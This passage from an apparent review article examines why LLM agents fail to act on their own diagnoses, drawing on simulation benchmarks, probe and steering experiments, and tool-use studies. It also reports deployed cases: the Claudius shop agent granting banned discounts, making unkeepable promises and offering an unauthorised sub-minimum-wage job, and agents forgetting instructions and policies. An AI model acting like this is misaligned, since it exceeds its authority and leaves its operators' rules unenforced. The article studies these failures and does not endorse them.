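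The naming score also ignores false alarms. An agent could name every disruption without delay by listing all six factors every week. DeepSeek and Grok may have been quick because they tended to over-report disruptions, in which case they spent some money on problems that didn't exist. Deb and Krishnan checked this for Claude Sonnet 5 on the nine seeds where it scored below zero, and found that about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. They report no such check for the two weakest models.

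### Ordering too little and spending too much

Deb and Krishnan illustrate two opposite failures with individual runs. The first comes from Claude Sonnet 5's run on the seed from the worked example, where the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 and demand rose in week 20. In week 16, Claude noted that congestion was building and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It wrote that it had "104 units in transit" and that more orders would add to "an already oversized pipeline", then ordered nothing. Those units were held up by the congestion it had described. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 per week.

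Claude was wrong to count on the stranded units to meet demand in the coming weeks, but its decision not to order by sea in week 22 did little harm. A new sea order would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, too late to help during the congestion. The 104 stranded units landed that same week and were more than enough for the two weeks that remained. Air freight could have helped, but it cost $15 a unit to avoid a $20 penalty, so a full load of 20 units would have saved only $100 a week. Any expensive mistake must therefore have come earlier, and Claude still finished ahead of the simpler program.

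In the other run, a canal closed for two weeks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified the closure. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rate for a month, flown in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, with 117 already on the way. Those 197 units alone were nearly ten weeks' supply. In week 6 DeepSeek correctly reported that the canal was reopening, but it couldn't cancel what it had bought, and its costs stayed high until week 8. Its skill on that seed was −1.45.

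In both runs, the agent's orders matched its written reasoning, so neither run shows a reflection-action gap. They fit the wider knowing-doing gap only if knowing that the port is congested or the canal is closed counts as knowing what to order. A measure of the wider gap has to include excessive action because, as DeepSeek's run shows, an agent can correctly identify a problem and then spend more on protection than the problem would have cost.

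Claude stopped ordering on one seed, but on others it made the opposite mistake and bought too much protection. On each of the nine seeds where it scored below zero, it spent more on air freight than the total amount by which it lost to the simpler program.

Deb and Krishnan describe GPT-5.4 as erring towards inaction. It named freight-rate spikes and serious quality problems in its rationales, but it never locked in its rate in 87% of the seeds with a spike, and never paid for an inspection in 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems. However, GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill of the four models, and some of this restraint seems sensible given the benchmark's own prices.

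An agent that correctly identifies a problem and does nothing may have found the cheapest response. An inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of the defective units in a delivery. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 defective units on average, and an inspection recovers 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves $15 in repairs and, at best, a $20 shortage penalty, so the expected saving is at most about $29, and the inspection is worth buying only for larger deliveries. Fixing the freight rate has no upfront cost, but it locks in the current week's rate, so it doesn't help once the spike has arrived.

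### Why empty shelves are a poor measure of inaction

Deb and Krishnan also calculate a knowing-doing rate:

KD = Pr(stockout in week t | a truly stressed factor is named in week t)

On the seeds with persistent disruptions, demand exceeded the available stock (a stockout) in 34% to 43% of correctly diagnosed weeks. These percentages alone don't show how often the agents knew about the problem and did nothing about it.

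| Model | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks, persistent seeds | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks, all seeds | Stockouts in undiagnosed weeks of disruption, all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 34% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 34% | 24% | 12% |

The last two columns show what is wrong with that reading. Every model ran out of stock more often in weeks when it noticed the disruption than in weeks when it missed it. Noticing the disruption probably didn't cause the shortages. Deb and Krishnan explain that a severe disruption is both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages, so the weeks when models noticed the disruption were already harder.

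The rate also counts shortages against agents that could no longer prevent them. Even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an agent that identifies a disruption in week 10 cannot prevent a stockout that week. Sea freight takes at least three weeks, and longer if the port is blocked. The decision that caused the stockout may have come before the disruption began, when the agent had no reason to order more.

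The knowing-doing rate counts every stockout equally, whether the importer was short by one unit or thirty, and excludes what the agent paid to avoid stockouts. Grok has the lowest rate on persistent seeds and overall, yet its mean skill is below zero. An agent that bought enough stock to survive every disruption would have a perfect rate despite spending far too much.

The benchmark allows a better measure because the agent and the stronger program face the same events. A researcher could count only the weeks in which the agent ran out of stock and the program did not, then check what the agent had written when it placed the orders that should have arrived by then. A shortage would count as a failure to act only if the agent had identified the problem while there was still time to prevent it.

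### Businesses whose managers keep waiting

In STOCKTAKE, the agent has to make a decision every week, even if that decision is to order nothing. Other simulated businesses make it easier for an agent to stray from its task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a vending machine over a long period. Each task is simple, but performance often deteriorates as the run goes on.

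According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold products. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it has a notepad and two searchable stores for older information. Each model completed five runs, but the human comparison comes from a single attempt. Deb and Krishnan add that the study ruled out a full context window as the cause of the decline. Several other causes remain possible because an agent's final wealth doesn't show whether it misjudged the business or judged it correctly and failed to act.

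*AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, describes Vending-Bench 2 as extending Vending-Bench to a simulated year, with an Arena version in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Anthropic has also let Claude run a real shop. Benchmarks of this kind mostly score the money an agent makes, so it is also hard to tell from their scores why an agent failed.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *CoffeeBench* describes a failure closer to the reflection-action gap. Agents run farms, roasters and retailers that trade coffee with one another. Stronger models looked for deals, while weaker ones mostly waited for others to approach them. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept producing coherent assessments and plans but repeatedly chose to do nothing, which the researchers call "idle drift". This suggests that the agent wasn't carrying out its plans, but it doesn't establish that Haiku had judged its business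 correctly, because coherent reasoning can still be mistaken.

A revised version of *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5 and tests eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. It doesn't report idle drift among its main results. Each model does three runs, managing one roaster for 90 simulated days in each. It can issue up to 20 market commands a day or end the day early with a command to wait.

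A program that only waits loses $2,806 in this market, mostly because the roaster has fixed costs of $30 a day. All eight models did better, but three earned less than a program that follows simple trading rules.

Counting an agent's actions isn't enough to tell whether it is neglecting its business. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 issued 772 commands per run, not counting waits, and earned $5,040. At its lowest, it issued 209 and lost $543. Kimi K3.1 Pro instead earned more when it did less, making $5,559 with 621 commands at the low setting and $3,559 with 968 at the high one. Kimi's difference may be chance, because results at the low setting varied widely over only three runs. But an agent that issues few commands may also have less worth doing. To show idle drift, a researcher has to find something the agent said it would do and then check whether it did it.

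Sugiura and colleagues have published the full records of their runs, which would make such a check possible. Claude Opus 5.5 kept a memo listing unpaid bills, expected income and the next day's tasks. On day 14, for example, it decided to start paying invoices on their due dates rather than earlier, and its later payments would show whether it did. The instructions allowed notes but did not require a memo, so checking these plans would also avoid one weakness of CivBench, whose agents had to write plans every turn.

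GPT-6 Astra relied less on remembering its routine tasks because it wrote a script that accepted offers above a minimum price, paid the bills that were due and listed unsold stock. It issued more than half of its market commands this way. Astra still had to run the script, but it didn't have to decide to pay each bill. At its lowest reasoning setting, it wrote no scripts and its income fell from $14,369 to $4,538. It also traded much less, so the missing scripts may account for only part of the drop.

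## What happens inside the model between belief and action

An agent's orders, moves or messages can show that it acted against its own diagnosis, but they don't show what went wrong between the diagnosis and the action. The model may have written the right diagnosis without using it, or settled on an action long before it finished reasoning. Researchers try to tell possibilities like these apart by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes text, or by changing those numbers to see whether the action changes. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect the internals of commercial ones.

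### Reading beliefs, inferring values and transplanting reasoning

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from these numbers, such as whether an agent in a game is carrying a key:

P(key) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers fit w and b on cases where they know the answer and test the probe on new cases. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes, a technique called steering.

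Researchers in this area call a probe's output a "belief". This is narrower than belief in the ordinary sense, because they choose the question and train the probe to match the facts.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. In its simplest form, it assumes that the agent picks action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(g(s_a)) / Σ exp(g(s_a′))

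where g(s_a) is the value of the situation that action a leads to, and the sum covers all the available actions. Suppose an agent at a junction goes right nine times out of ten and left once. The value of going right must then exceed the value of going left by ln 9, or about 2.2. The method treats every choice as a sign of preference, so an agent that often turned left by mistake would appear to like turning left.

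Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects a model's choice by transplanting it. They take the first part of the reasoning from decision B, paste it under the prompt for decision A, and make the model answer immediately. If the answer suits decision B, the pasted text had more influence than the prompt.

### When a preference settles in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies all three methods to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent has to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it sees the whole grid, reasons, and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

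They combined the probes and the inferred values into a measure of the gap:

R = max E[g(s_a′)] − E[g(s_a)]

where a is the move the agent made, the maximum covers all four moves, and E averages over the agent's possible states (its position, the key and the door), weighted by the probes' probabilities. A gap of zero means that no other move had a higher inferred value under the decoded belief.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an answer before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. They conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with beliefs. But the probes also became less accurate after reasoning. On states not seen in training, their accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. A less precise belief can lower the gap by itself, because averaging over many cells evens out the values of the four moves. A related measure, which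 compares the agent's move with the best move in each possible state separately, fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

The inferred values are a weak basis for either measure. They correctly predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after. Random guessing among the four possible moves would get 25%.

The evidence on timing is more direct. The researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced a choice each time. The average probability of the agent's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The model's top choice changed six times on average, and in the median decision the last change came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

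In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that stated the final choice. In all but about one in 750 of these, the forced answers had settled before that sentence, typically by more than 500 tokens. However, the settling point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its top choice would still change at least once.

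New information about the grid rarely explained these changes. The researchers questioned the model separately about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Only 14 of 682 changes of preference came with a change in whether any answer was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all the answers were correct before and after the change. The researchers also describe three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked, correctly said the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a separate question may bring out information the model didn't use when it moved.

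### Changing the text worked better than changing the activations

Transplanted reasoning strongly affected which move the model favored. In 396 mismatched pairs, the move that belonged to the pasted reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged to the prompt. This held even when the researchers pasted only the first tenth of the reasoning, which is surprising because the eventual move had a probability of only 0.35 at that stage in ordinary runs. The chosen pairs may not be typical, however.

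The experiment also doesn't separate belief from preference. Much of the agent's early reasoning describes the grid, so the pasted text probably gave the model the wrong position. A model that relied on this description would be acting sensibly on a false belief.

A second test avoids most of this problem. The researchers left the reasoning in place and added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when its original choice had a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. One sentence can therefore redirect the action, though less reliably when the model strongly prefers its original choice.

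Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers worked on the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could estimate fairly well how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random edit of the same size. When they replaced all the activations at one layer for those tokens with activations from another decision, the model made that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. The prompt and the earlier reasoning remained in place, so the model may have recovered the answer from them.

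The researchers say their measurements show separately whether information is available and whether the action is consistent with it, but not what causes each failure. The failed edits show only that these particular edits don't control the choice, so the model may still use the information.

### Needing a calculator and calling it

Tool calls allow a simpler test, because the model either makes the call or doesn't. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted a model as needing the tool for a problem if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without the tool. This accounts for differences in ability, since a sum that one model always gets right may be too hard for another.

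| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Needed calls that the model skipped | Other problems where it called anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 75% | 31% |

The models either called a tool they did not need or skipped one they needed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The skipped calls matter more for an agent's obligations, because an unneeded calculator call is a precaution that uses few resources. Such unneeded calls make up more than nine-tenths of Qwen3-8B's errors of these two kinds on arithmetic.

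Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict need and another to predict whether the model would call. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. The researchers compared the weights of the two probes, w_c for need and w_a for action:

similarity = (w_c · w_a) / (|w_c| |w_a|)

The similarity between the two directions in the activations is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly aligned in the middle layers on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, where the model determines what to write next, the similarity was close to zero in all four models. A check on the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

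The researchers take the near-zero similarity between the probes for need and for calling as the reason a model that registers a need doesn't act on it. But the low similarity may only be another measure of the mismatch between need and calling. If a model's calls hardly depend on its needs, probes for the two will tend to point in different directions, whatever the cause. On arithmetic, the published counts give a correlation between need and calling of only −0.07 to 0.22.

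Cheng and colleagues also attribute most errors to the step from belief to action, because the need probe was usually right when the call was wrong. But they trained that probe to match the true need, which keeps errors in the belief stage low and places most of the mismatch in the action stage. On arithmetic, the probe may also be detecting that a sum is long rather than a belief that the model will get it wrong. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the length of each problem would help distinguish the two.

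When the models first had to say whether they needed a tool, their answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with true need (0.07 to 0.23). They then mostly acted on those answers. Statement and action disagreed on 2% to 5% of arithmetic problems for three of the models and 20% for Llama-3.2-3B. On factual questions, the disagreement ranged from 0% to 36%. So on arithmetic, once the models had stated a judgement, the main problem was that it was wrong. Asking the question also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

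Steering was far more effective here than in the grid world. Adding or subtracting the action direction corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66.2% to 99.1% on factual questions. This shows that the action direction affects whether the model makes a call. The researchers did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output reveals a model's internal belief, and they describe the need probe as correlational. They could still have tested whether the need signal influences the action at all by counting how often steering along it produced a call.

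The researchers used the need probe to overrule the model, forcing a calculator call when the probe predicted need and blocking one otherwise. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, mismatches on new problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Most of that gain was possible without the probe, because Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 14% of the problems, so blocking every call would have reduced mismatches to about 14%. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence that the probe helps. That model needed the calculator for 41% of the problems, so blocking every call would not have helped, yet the probe reduced mismatches from 37.8% to 14.8%.

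### Knowing an opponent and playing badly

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap in games where a player has to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. For four of the five hidden facts, probes recovered the fact more accurately than the models stated it when asked.

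In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the prompt lists the payoffs. The researchers took the decoded belief about the opponent and calculated the best response to it:

best action = the a that maximises Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

where b(a′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays a′, and u is the resulting payoff. In the paper's sample prompt, A earns 4.2 points if the opponent plays A and 4.4 if the opponent plays B, while B earns 9.6 and 7.9. If the opponent plays A 60% of the time, A is worth 4.3 points on average and B 8.9.

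Playing the best response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure exaggerates the problem, because even a model that chose the better action 90% of the time would earn slightly less than a program that always chose it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, while the best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

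Much of this loss may have nothing to do with beliefs. In the sample game, B has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and if they drew each one independently, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in about half of all games. A model that doesn't choose that action has failed to compare the listed payoffs.

In the same experiment, part of the loss came from Llama's bias toward the option labeled A. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but when it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. When Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A, not the option's position in the list. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs across all the games.

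Steering the decoded belief moved the models' play towards the intended strategy in around 70% of trials of the simple game, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in a poker game, the result was near chance. In one set of games, the models played best when the opponent's type was hardest to decode. The researchers suggest that the models may then have acted directly on the listed payoffs and past moves, without forming the belief the probe was meant to detect.

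The gap appears to shrink in stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened with three.

### When reasoning leads to the act

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, compared 18 models on 1,076 tasks. In one test, the model had to list the tools it would need without using any. In a separate test, it worked on the task normally. The researchers classified each result by whether the model listed the right tools and whether it used them, and defined

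DirGap = (share listed right, used wrong) − (share listed wrong, used right)

A positive value means that the model knows what to do more often than it does it. On the 310 tasks where every part needs an external tool, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which answers without extended reasoning, listed the right tools but failed to use them in 43.87% of cases. It used the right tools but failed to list them in 1.29%, so the gap was 42.58 points. For the thinking version, the figures were 4.31% and 2.35%, a gap of 1.96 points.

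| Model | Every part needs a tool | Some parts need a tool | No part needs a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | +42.58 | −4.35 | −37.18 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | +1.96 | −9.16 | +6.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instruct | +10.00 | −5.97 | +8.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | +3.87 | −13.92 | +33.67 |
| GPT-5 | +15.81 | +72.55 | +35.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +44.51 | +25.27 | +10.30 |

The drop for Qwen3 is large, but 55 of the 310 tasks appear to be missing from the thinking version's results, because its percentages fit a total of 255. Even if it had listed the right tools and then failed to use them in all 55, its gap would be about 19 points, still less than half that of the instruct version. The two versions may differ in training as well as in whether they reason first.

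A model can correctly judge every task that needs a tool by always saying that a tool is needed, so its accuracy on those tasks is weak evidence that it knows when to use one. The instruct version nearly always said this, and it correctly judged only 8% of the tasks that needed no tool. In 39% of these tasks, it said a tool was needed but then answered directly. This counts as acting correctly despite a wrong judgement, although much the same behaviour was a failure on the tasks that did need a tool.

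Reasoning did not reduce the models' unnecessary tool calls. On tasks that needed no tool, the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said so but called one anyway in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for the instruct version. On tasks where only some parts needed a tool, GPT-5 listed the right tools for 82% of tasks but used the right set for only 9%. Li and colleagues still judged 63% of its answers to these tasks correct, so using the wrong set of tools did not always lead to a wrong answer.

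DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has an even larger gap than the instruct version of Qwen3, so reasoning alone isn't enough to close it. These figures measure a knowing-doing gap rather than a reflection-action gap, because the models listed and used the tools in separate tests, and no model had a written judgement in its context when it acted.

### When reasoning replaces the act

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older study, seems to point the other way. It examined agents fixing software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. Overthinking took three forms. Some agents kept planning and hardly acted, some ended the task because they predicted the outcome without checking it, and some issued several dependent actions at once without waiting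 to see whether the earlier ones had worked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10 without seeing whether the fix had succeeded. Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The results section covers 3,908 runs from 19 models, though the abstract gives 4,018.

Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. The text describes this as nearly three times higher, but the averages differ by a factor of about 1.6. Each additional point was associated with a resolution rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among other models. Hard bugs could cause both long deliberation and failure, so these slopes don't show how much harm the overthinking did. The score also combines inaction with hasty action, and only the unexecuted plans resemble the reflection-action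 gap.

OpenAI's o1 overthought less at high reasoning effort than at low effort, with average overthinking scores of 2.43 and 2.77. The paper reports the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages give a difference of 14%. At high effort, o1 also resolved 29.1% of bugs, compared with 21.0% at low effort, but cost $1,400 instead of $400.

The way o1 issued its actions made a bigger difference. When it used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls instead of writing actions as ordinary text, its resolution rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. On another benchmark, the same change raised its score only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that the format can't explain the whole improvement. Still, some of what looks like a preference for thinking may have been difficulty turning a decision into a valid action.

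The two studies are compatible because they test different uses of reasoning. In the tasks from Li and colleagues, the model can often work out from the request alone that it needs a tool, and reasoning lets it do so before answering. A coding agent, however, needs facts that it can get only from its environment. It can work out that it owes the developer a message once the build ends, but it has to query the server to find out whether the build has ended. Reasoning helps if it leads the agent to make that query, but the agent may instead predict the answer and carry on, in which case reasoning has replaced the query.

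The models in the overthinking study are now old, so its averages may not apply to current agents, but the distinction doesn't depend on those averages.

### How far the evidence supports each explanation

These experiments all concern decisions that are due immediately, so they may explain why an agent fails to make a call now, but they can't explain why it forgets a promise it made an hour ago.

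Habit is the best-supported explanation. Sobotka and colleagues swapped labels in simple games and showed that a preference for the letter A affects choices, at least in the open-weight models they tested. There is only suggestive evidence that habit also drives agents' failures to call tools. No single habit would explain how agents use tools, since Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often but the search tool too rarely. A model could have a different habit for each kind of task, much as the bandit player avoided untried arms and the trading agents continued their earlier pattern.

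Cheng and colleagues showed that probes for need and for action point in nearly unrelated directions when the model starts its answer. This separation may cause the skipped calls, but that is a conjecture. The grid-world results are a reason for caution, because information that a probe could read easily gave the researchers little control over the agent's move.

Another proposal is that the stated reasoning doesn't drive the choice. The grid-world experiments contradict this as a general claim, since a single added sentence often changed the move. But they do suggest that the later part of the reasoning mostly elaborates on a choice the model has already made. An agent that writes a sound argument for messaging the developer may therefore have chosen to do something else before it finished the argument. Nobody has yet shown this in an agent that had promised to send a message.

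The idea that models learn to describe acts instead of performing them remains a conjecture. A model learns much of its language from text in which people write "I've told them" and no tool call appears, so it may produce that sentence whether or not it has made the call. o1's improvement with built-in tool calls fits this idea but also has simpler explanations, such as fewer formatting errors. None of these studies varied the training text. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with every announcement followed by its call and the other with the announcements removed. It would then compare how often each copy announces an act without performing it.

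## Cases from deployed agents

Most of the experiments so far took place in games, simulations and test suites, and few of the agents dealt with real customers or staff. Claude models have also run two real shops, where they announced decisions and then failed to follow them. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, helped set up both shops.

### A ban on discounts that lasted days

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop, a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in the company's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025 under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid going bankrupt. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop.

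Customers talked Claudius into discount codes, price cuts and free items, including a tungsten cube. When one of them asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off even though they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

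Claudius is unlikely to have changed its plan for a good reason. Nearly all of its customers were still Anthropic employees, so the argument it had accepted still held.

It's harder to say which stage failed. Anthropic calls memory a substantial challenge in this phase. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, so Claudius depended on its notes. If it never recorded the decision, or didn't reread its notes, the failure was one of retention. But Anthropic also speculates that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant requests. It may have remembered the ban and given in anyway, which would be a failure of execution. The published account doesn't include the notes or the prompt from when Claudius issued the first new code, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

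A ban is also harder to keep than a single task is to complete, because it has to hold every time a customer asks. An agent that refused 95% of requests for a discount would have about a 64% chance of granting at least one discount in 20 requests. The return of the codes therefore doesn't show that Claudius had abandoned its decision altogether.

Claudius made other commitments that it may not have acted on or could not keep. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. By Tang and colleagues' test, it needed to save a note in the same turn to back up that promise. Anthropic lists the exchange as a missed opportunity and doesn't report whether Claudius saved one. On April 1, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue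 blazer and a red tie. This was an empty commitment because a language model can't physically deliver anything.

### What procedures, tools and a manager changed

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase in which the shop did much better. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with new instructions, software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, a web browser and a tool for setting itself reminders. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

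Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. The new prompts made it check both with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

A quoted delivery time is a promise, so this procedure helped at the formation stage by leading Claudius to make promises it was more likely to keep. The report doesn't give the share of orders that arrived on time in either phase, or the effect of the reminder tool. It therefore doesn't show that Claudius became better at keeping promises once it had made them.

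The developers also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Seymour wrote that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could fall below a 50% margin. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up revenue entirely. Because some of the generosity had only changed form, counting discount codes alone would overstate how well the agents had learned to follow their pricing rules.

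Seymour, the manager agent, told Claudius to "execute with discipline", but the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the shop may have made money despite Seymour, which used the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Stricter prompts eventually reduced the overnight chatter and the unwise discounts.

These comparisons have no control group. The model, the instructions and the tools all changed between the phases, and Anthropic notes that employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them.

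Even in the second phase, Claudius proposed things it could not do. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it planned to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the same employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which was well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. It backed down only when another employee pointed this out.

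The agents handled one reversal well. An engineer asked for a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January delivery, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the plan, apologised and explained why. In the discount-code case, the agents had learned nothing that justified a reversal, and they did not tell the people involved.

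### A store manager that lost its own handbook

In 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. It also wrote an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness.

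One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness and that, in Andon Labs' words, the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. It's unclear whether any of the warnings was the formal one the policy required.

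Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was right for the job. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* adds that Luna first recommended a formal warning. Luna recommended dismissal only when the lab asked it to think harder about whether the employee was suitable. Andon Labs staff reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

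The warning is better evidence of whether Luna kept to its own rules than the dismissal that made the headlines. The policy required a formal warning after the third late arrival, whereas dismissal was optional. Luna recommended a warning after the lab sent it to look for the rule, which suggests that the handbook was still in storage and that Luna could apply it. Luna's failure to issue the warning was a failure of retention, because the handbook had dropped out of the text it was working from. Each late arrival was also a cue to look up the policy, but apparently none led Luna to do so.

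Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier. That is plausible, but the lab had no human manager for comparison. It replayed the scenario with other models, and The Star reports that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict while weaker ones were more hesitant. This result concerns how the models judged the employee and doesn't show whether they would have remembered the policy without a reminder, which Luna failed to do.

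The reports also differ on which model was responsible. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a post by Andon Labs, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the decision. Both could be right if the lab changed the model along the way, in which case the model that recommended the dismissal would be different from the one that lost track of the handbook.

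Luna also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee asking if someone could come in. According to IBTimes UK, Andon Labs blames many of Luna's mistakes on poor memory, because information sometimes drops out of its working context. The missing rota was noticed within a day because the shop needed staff. A missed warning caused no such disruption, and the lapse lasted until people at the lab stepped in.

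### Instructions and records that agents stop using

Personal agents can lose an instruction in the same way. Yue, a user of the personal agent OpenClaw, had tested an email workflow in a test inbox for weeks without trouble (Fortune, 2026). When she moved the agent to her real inbox, it lost her original instruction. She had to run to her computer as if "defusing a bomb", and she later called the episode a "rookie mistake".

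The weeks of successful testing suggest that the agent had understood the instruction, so this too looks like a failure of retention. A real inbox usually contains far more text than a test one, so the agent may have to summarise its history sooner and may drop the instruction sooner. This explanation is an inference, but it points to a weakness of testing on a small inbox, which can show that an agent follows an instruction but not how long the agent will retain it.

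Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes AI Village, a project by the organisation AI Digest in which models from several developers share an environment where they can send emails, build websites and post on social media. The models work together on open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity, so the project might seem a likely place to find agents breaking promises to one another.

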